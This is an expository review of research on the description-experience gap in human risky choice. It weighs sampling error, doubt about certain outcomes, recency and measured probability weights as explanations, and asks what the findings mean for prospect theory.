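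The 56 students in the main analysis gambled more on gains than on losses when they chose from experience, but did the opposite when they chose from description. Unlucky draws cannot explain this, because the first outcomes from each risky door were evenly split and people received the better outcome about half the time overall. A second experiment, with 27 people, stopped the feedback after a training period to rule out the excitement of immediate wins and losses as the cause. People still gambled more on gains than on losses when they chose between doors.

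If people relied on small samples, they would gamble in half of all trials here, for both gains and losses and whatever the sample size, so something else must be affecting choices from experience. People may learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, found that models of learning and memory explained people's choices better than changes in probability weighting and in the valuation of outcomes, and some of their models had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. But if people adjusted twice as fast to good surprises as to bad ones, the running value of the gamble would settle at about 27 points for gains, against a sure 20, and at about −13 for losses, against a sure −20. They would then favour the gamble for both gains and losses, which Ludvig and Spetch's participants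 did not do.

Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people may have a separate utility curve for experienced payoffs, in which 40 points feel more than twice as good as 20. Such a curve could have led more of Barron and Erev's participants to gamble in the pair with a certain option, but under expected utility no curve can reverse a preference between the two common ratio problems. At most, it would make a preference for the gamble clearer in that pair, where the difference in expected utility is four times as large and random errors matter less. It would also have made the gamble with a 10 percent chance of 32 more attractive, but most of Barron and Erev's participants turned that gamble down.

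## Single choices after sampling, and the challenge to prospect theory

To test whether repeated choice had caused the reversal, Hertwig and colleagues took six problems from the 2003 study, including both common ratio problems, and used the sampling paradigm, where only one choice counts. If it had, this design should not have reproduced the 2003 results.

The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the problems, and half sampled from two unmarked buttons until they felt ready to choose. Each person answered three of the six problems, so 25 people faced each problem in each format. The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button.

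| Group | Safer option chosen, certain pair | Safer option chosen, scaled-down pair |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 64% | 36% |
| Samplers | 12% | 56% |

The readers showed an ordinary certainty effect of 28 points, while the samplers showed a reversed effect of 44 points, much larger than the 12 points in 2003. Across the six problems, the samplers' choice rates correlated at 0.93 with those from the 2003 feedback experiments. Their correlation with the readers' rates, calculated from the published percentages, was −0.67, though six problems are too few for a precise estimate. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people underweight rare events because they learn from experience, not because they choose repeatedly, and called for two different theories of risky choice.

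### Sampling error

People learn little about a rare event from fifteen draws. In the problem that offered 32 with a 10 percent chance, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that such sampling error explains almost the whole result. In their view, the error is statistical rather than psychological, and it does not show that people underweight the probabilities they have observed.

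Fox and Hadar obtained the raw data and checked how often choices agreed with prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. Only 27 percent of the samplers' choices agreed when the predictions used the true probabilities, but 69 percent agreed when they used the frequencies each person had observed. Among the readers, 63 percent agreed. Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students who also estimated the probabilities. The median correlation between estimated and observed frequencies was 0.97, so the students had not misjudged what they saw by much. Fox and Hadar concluded that the call for two theories was premature.

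The samplers in the certain pair had also been unusually lucky. Twenty-four of the 25 saw the 0 in fewer than one draw in five, so their draws from the gamble averaged more than 3.2. With fair draws, at most about two thirds of people would be this lucky, for any number of draws from two upward. After seven draws, the gamble's observed average would be above 3 for only 58 percent of people. The 88 percent rate of gambling, and the 44-point reversal that depends on it, are therefore probably too high as estimates of what samplers usually do.

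Even with the observed frequencies, however, prospect theory matched only 56 percent of the samplers' choices in the certain pair, little better than a coin toss, against 76 percent in the scaled-down pair. Its overall success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fox and Hadar calculated that if 100 people drew eight times from each button in the choice between a 2.5 percent chance of 32 and a 25 percent chance of 3, about 73 would see only zeros from the first button and at least one 3 from the second. Almost any theory predicts that those 73 will choose the second button.

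The much simpler rule of choosing the option with the higher observed average also predicts choices well, and people can follow it without working out or weighting probabilities. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the raw data from 80 sets of sampling experiments, with 4,400 people and about 45,000 choices. People typically chose the option with the higher observed average 66 percent of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89 percent of the time when they had missed at least one.

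### A payoff that has never failed

Samplers also never know that the 3 is certain, however many draws they make. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, credit Hadar and Fox with showing that this ignorance affects choices, and note that doubts about a sure payoff might alone reverse the certainty effect.

Suppose someone has drawn seven 3s from one button, and six 4s and a 0 from the other. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate chances from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, so the estimated chance of another 3 is eight in nine and that of another 4 is seven in nine. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, the first button is then worth 1.83 and the second 2.00, so prospect theory predicts that the person will choose the second. If the person knew that the 3 was certain, the first button would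 be worth 2.63, and the theory would predict that they choose it instead.

Experience with other buttons can create this kind of doubt. In one experiment, 68 students drew ten times from each button in both common ratio problems. Those who began with the certain pair chose the safer option 73 percent of the time in that pair and 59 percent of the time in the scaled-down pair, which is an ordinary certainty effect. The effect reversed for those who began with the scaled-down pair, where both buttons sometimes pay nothing. They chose the safer option 42 percent of the time in that pair and then took the sure 3 only 29 percent of the time in the certain pair.

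Labels can also have the opposite effect. In another study, 28 percent of people chose the button that always paid 3 when the buttons were blank, and 60 percent chose it when each button listed its possible payoffs. Part of that increase may have a different cause, because the labels also showed anyone who had not yet seen a 0 that the gamble could pay nothing.

People who doubt the 3 have a reason to gamble in the certain pair, but that doubt doesn't obviously explain why 56 percent of Hertwig and colleagues' samplers preferred the safer option in the scaled-down pair. Sampling error may explain part of that preference. A person who draws seven times from each option has a 21 percent chance of never seeing the 4 and a 13 percent chance of never seeing the 3.

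Participants' doubt about whether the safe option was certain is a less convincing explanation of the feedback experiments. Someone who presses a key hundreds of times has good reason to believe that it always pays 3. In the 2017 experiment by Erev and colleagues, participants could read that the 3 was certain, yet they still chose it less often once they began to see outcomes.

### What remains when samples are accurate

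If sampling error were the only cause of the description–experience gap, the gap should disappear when people observe accurate frequencies. Researchers have tried several ways of showing people accurate frequencies, and Wulff and colleagues collected the results.

| Method | Gap found, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher payments, which led people to draw more | 13 |
| Large fixed samples, such as 100 draws | 14.8 to 19.8 |
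| Fixed samples that reproduced the true probabilities | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| Draws adjusted to stay close to the true probabilities | 4.1 and 26.1 |
| Descriptions based on what a sampler had observed | 4.8 and 10 |

The average across these methods was 14.8 points. The low figures in the last row are hard to interpret, because matching a description to someone's sample can make the choice trivial. If a sampler never saw the 32, the matching description is a choice between a sure 0 and a sure 3, and readers and samplers will agree.

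Wulff and colleagues avoided these difficulties by searching their data for trials in which the frequencies people observed happened to be within 10 percent of the true values. The gap remained in the 3,681 trials they found, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough of these trials to examine separately. They consider sampling error the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

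Hertwig and colleagues also proposed recency as a cause. In their data, the later half of a person's draws predicted 75 percent of choices and the earlier half only 59 percent. Wulff and colleagues found the same advantage for later draws when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This makes recency look less like a feature of memory, because people who stop as soon as they see something decisive will appear to rely on their last few draws even if they remember all of them equally well.

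Wulff and colleagues measured the size of the gap in two ways, counting choices that suggest underweighting of the rarest outcome and choices that depart from prospect theory's predictions. Over all problems, the average gap was 9.7 points on the first measure and 13.4 on the second. It was about 20 points on both measures when people chose between a sure option and a risky one, but only 2.1 and 7.5 points when both options were risky. Some of this difference comes from the problems themselves, because the effects can cancel out when both options contain an unlikely outcome. In 40 percent of the choices between two risky options, the two measures predicted the same choice, so no gap could appear.

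These averages also suggest that a typical gap is too small to reverse a typical certainty effect. When the rarest outcome had a probability above 0.15, as in both common ratio problems, sampling shifted choices by 17 or 18 points if one option was sure and by almost nothing if both were risky. Shifts of that size would reduce the 28-point certainty effect among Hertwig and colleagues' readers to between 8 and 14 points. A reversal would require an unusually large gap, an unusually weak certainty effect or particular circumstances, such as the order of problems. This is only a rough guide because the averages cover many different gambles, but it suggests that the gap is much more robust than the reversal.

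### Measuring the weights

Choices alone do not reveal how people weight probabilities, because someone may also refuse a gamble if they value a larger prize only slightly more than a smaller one. To look beyond sampling error, Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, compared people who read descriptions of the gambles with people who could learn the exact probabilities from experience. According to Aydogan and Gao, that comparison showed which group gave rare outcomes more weight, but not whether either group gave them more weight than their probability warranted.

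Aydogan and Gao therefore measured utilities first. Their participants were students in Rotterdam, 88 of whom entered the analysis. Each person compared two gambles that both had a 33 percent chance of the larger prize. One paid 24 or otherwise 17, and the other paid some larger amount or otherwise 9. The researchers adjusted that larger amount until the person found the gambles about equally good, then put it in place of the 24 and repeated the procedure, five times in all. Every increase had to make up for the same loss, getting 9 and not 17, so

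w(0.33) × [u(new prize) − u(previous prize)] = [1 − w(0.33)] × [u(17) − u(9)]

The right-hand side is the same each time, so the successive prizes are equally spaced in utility, whatever weight the person gives to a 33 percent chance.

Each person then made seven choices between a sure amount and a gamble whose better prize had a probability between 5 and 95 percent. Each sure amount was set so that someone who took the probabilities at face value would be indifferent. Anyone who gambled was giving the better prize more weight than its probability, and anyone who took the sure amount was giving it less.

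For these choices, 45 people read what was in two urns of 20 balls each. The other 43 knew only the number of balls and drew every ball from both urns without replacement. This removed sampling error and any doubt about whether an outcome was certain, since a person who had seen the same amount on all 20 balls knew that the urn could pay nothing else.

The samplers overweighted rare outcomes significantly less than the readers did (p = 0.031). Among samplers, the evidence was about evenly split between overweighting and underweighting a 5 percent chance of the better prize, and favoured underweighting a 10 percent chance by about nine to one. It did not favour overweighting of large probabilities, which a full reversal would also require.

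Aydogan and Gao also fitted a curve with a parameter that equals 1 when people respond to differences in probability without the usual distortion, and falls below 1 as the distortion grows. The parameter was 0.43 for readers and 0.61 for samplers. By their criterion this difference was not credible, because its 95 percent interval included zero, but the interval was wide, ranging from 0.16 lower for samplers to 0.52 higher. The evidence against a reversal is firmer, because the interval for the samplers' own parameter, 0.37 to 0.87, lies entirely below 1.

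They did not use the common ratio problems, but their estimates can be applied to those problems. The median participant's utility was almost exactly proportional to money, though individuals varied widely. For someone with that utility, the samplers' curve makes an 80 percent chance of 4 worth 1.74, far less than the sure 3. In the scaled-down pair, it makes the riskier option worth 0.50 and the safer one 0.43. People with these weights would therefore show an ordinary certainty effect.

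Other researchers have found that experience makes the distortion stronger. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues reported three such experiments in 2016. In the figures that Wulff and colleagues compiled, the same kind of parameter was 0.73 for description and 0.55 for experience in the first experiment, 0.96 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.65 and 0.42 in the third. In the same year, David Kellen and colleagues found a drop from 0.66 for description to 0.53 for experience. One possible reason is that people who are unsure of the probabilities shift their estimates towards one half.

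Glöckner's and Kellen's groups mostly used choices between two risky options, whereas Aydogan and Gao always offered a sure amount. Wulff and colleagues saw a similar division in their own data. Choices from experience between a sure and a risky option fitted roughly undistorted probability weights, while choices between two risky options fitted the usual overweighting of rare outcomes. They rightly advised caution about this result, because 12 of the earlier analyses they reviewed indicated underweighting and 14 indicated overweighting, and two research teams had reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

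More recent evidence does not fit that division neatly. Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025), in *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*, asked 100 people in Germany to choose between hypothetical painkillers that might not work and might have side effects, so both options were risky. Each person made 60 choices from description and 60 after sampling. The weighting parameter was 0.43 for description and 0.71 for experience, and this time the gap was credible. The analysis used the frequencies each person had observed, so unseen side effects do not explain the gap. People who sampled more also tended to show a larger difference between the two conditions, the opposite of what one would expect if small samples caused the difference. But the choices had no real consequences, and these weights, like Aydogan and Gao's, showed a weaker distortion rather than a reversed one.

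### Which part of prospect theory is in question

In this dispute, researchers have often conflated three claims: that people choose differently when they learn from experience, that they weight probabilities differently, and that prospect theory is false. The experiments with accurate samples support the first claim. Feedback experiments also support it, including those that Nasioulas and colleagues published in 2026, though their participants often took more risks before seeing any outcomes. The source of information can therefore affect choices even when people have not learned from outcomes.

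Hertwig and Erev noted in their 2009 synthesis that choices can differ even if the fitted weighting curve does not show underweighting of rare events, so a difference in choices does not establish a difference in weights. The measured weights seem to depend on how people learn, but researchers disagree about the direction of the change, and studies that used the observed frequencies rarely provide consistent evidence of a reversed curve.

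Whether any of this refutes prospect theory depends on what the theory is meant to cover. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it for gambles with stated probabilities, so choices made without stated probabilities cannot show that it fails there. Fox and Hadar defend a broader version, the two-stage model, in which people first judge how likely an outcome is and then weight that judgement as they would a stated probability. This version makes predictions about choices from experience, and Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam reported a result in 2009 that is hard to reconcile with it. Their participants overestimated the chance of a rare event, yet chose as if it were less likely than it was. The two-stage model predicts the opposite, because it gives small judged probabilities extra weight. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains gives a judged probability of 21 percent a weight of about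 0.27.

Defenders of prospect theory can answer that it describes single decisions, whereas Barron and Yechiam's participants chose repeatedly with feedback. The same answer would apply to Barron and Erev's original reversal. But this defence narrows the range of behaviour that prospect theory explains, and repeated choices with small stakes and visible results would need another explanation.
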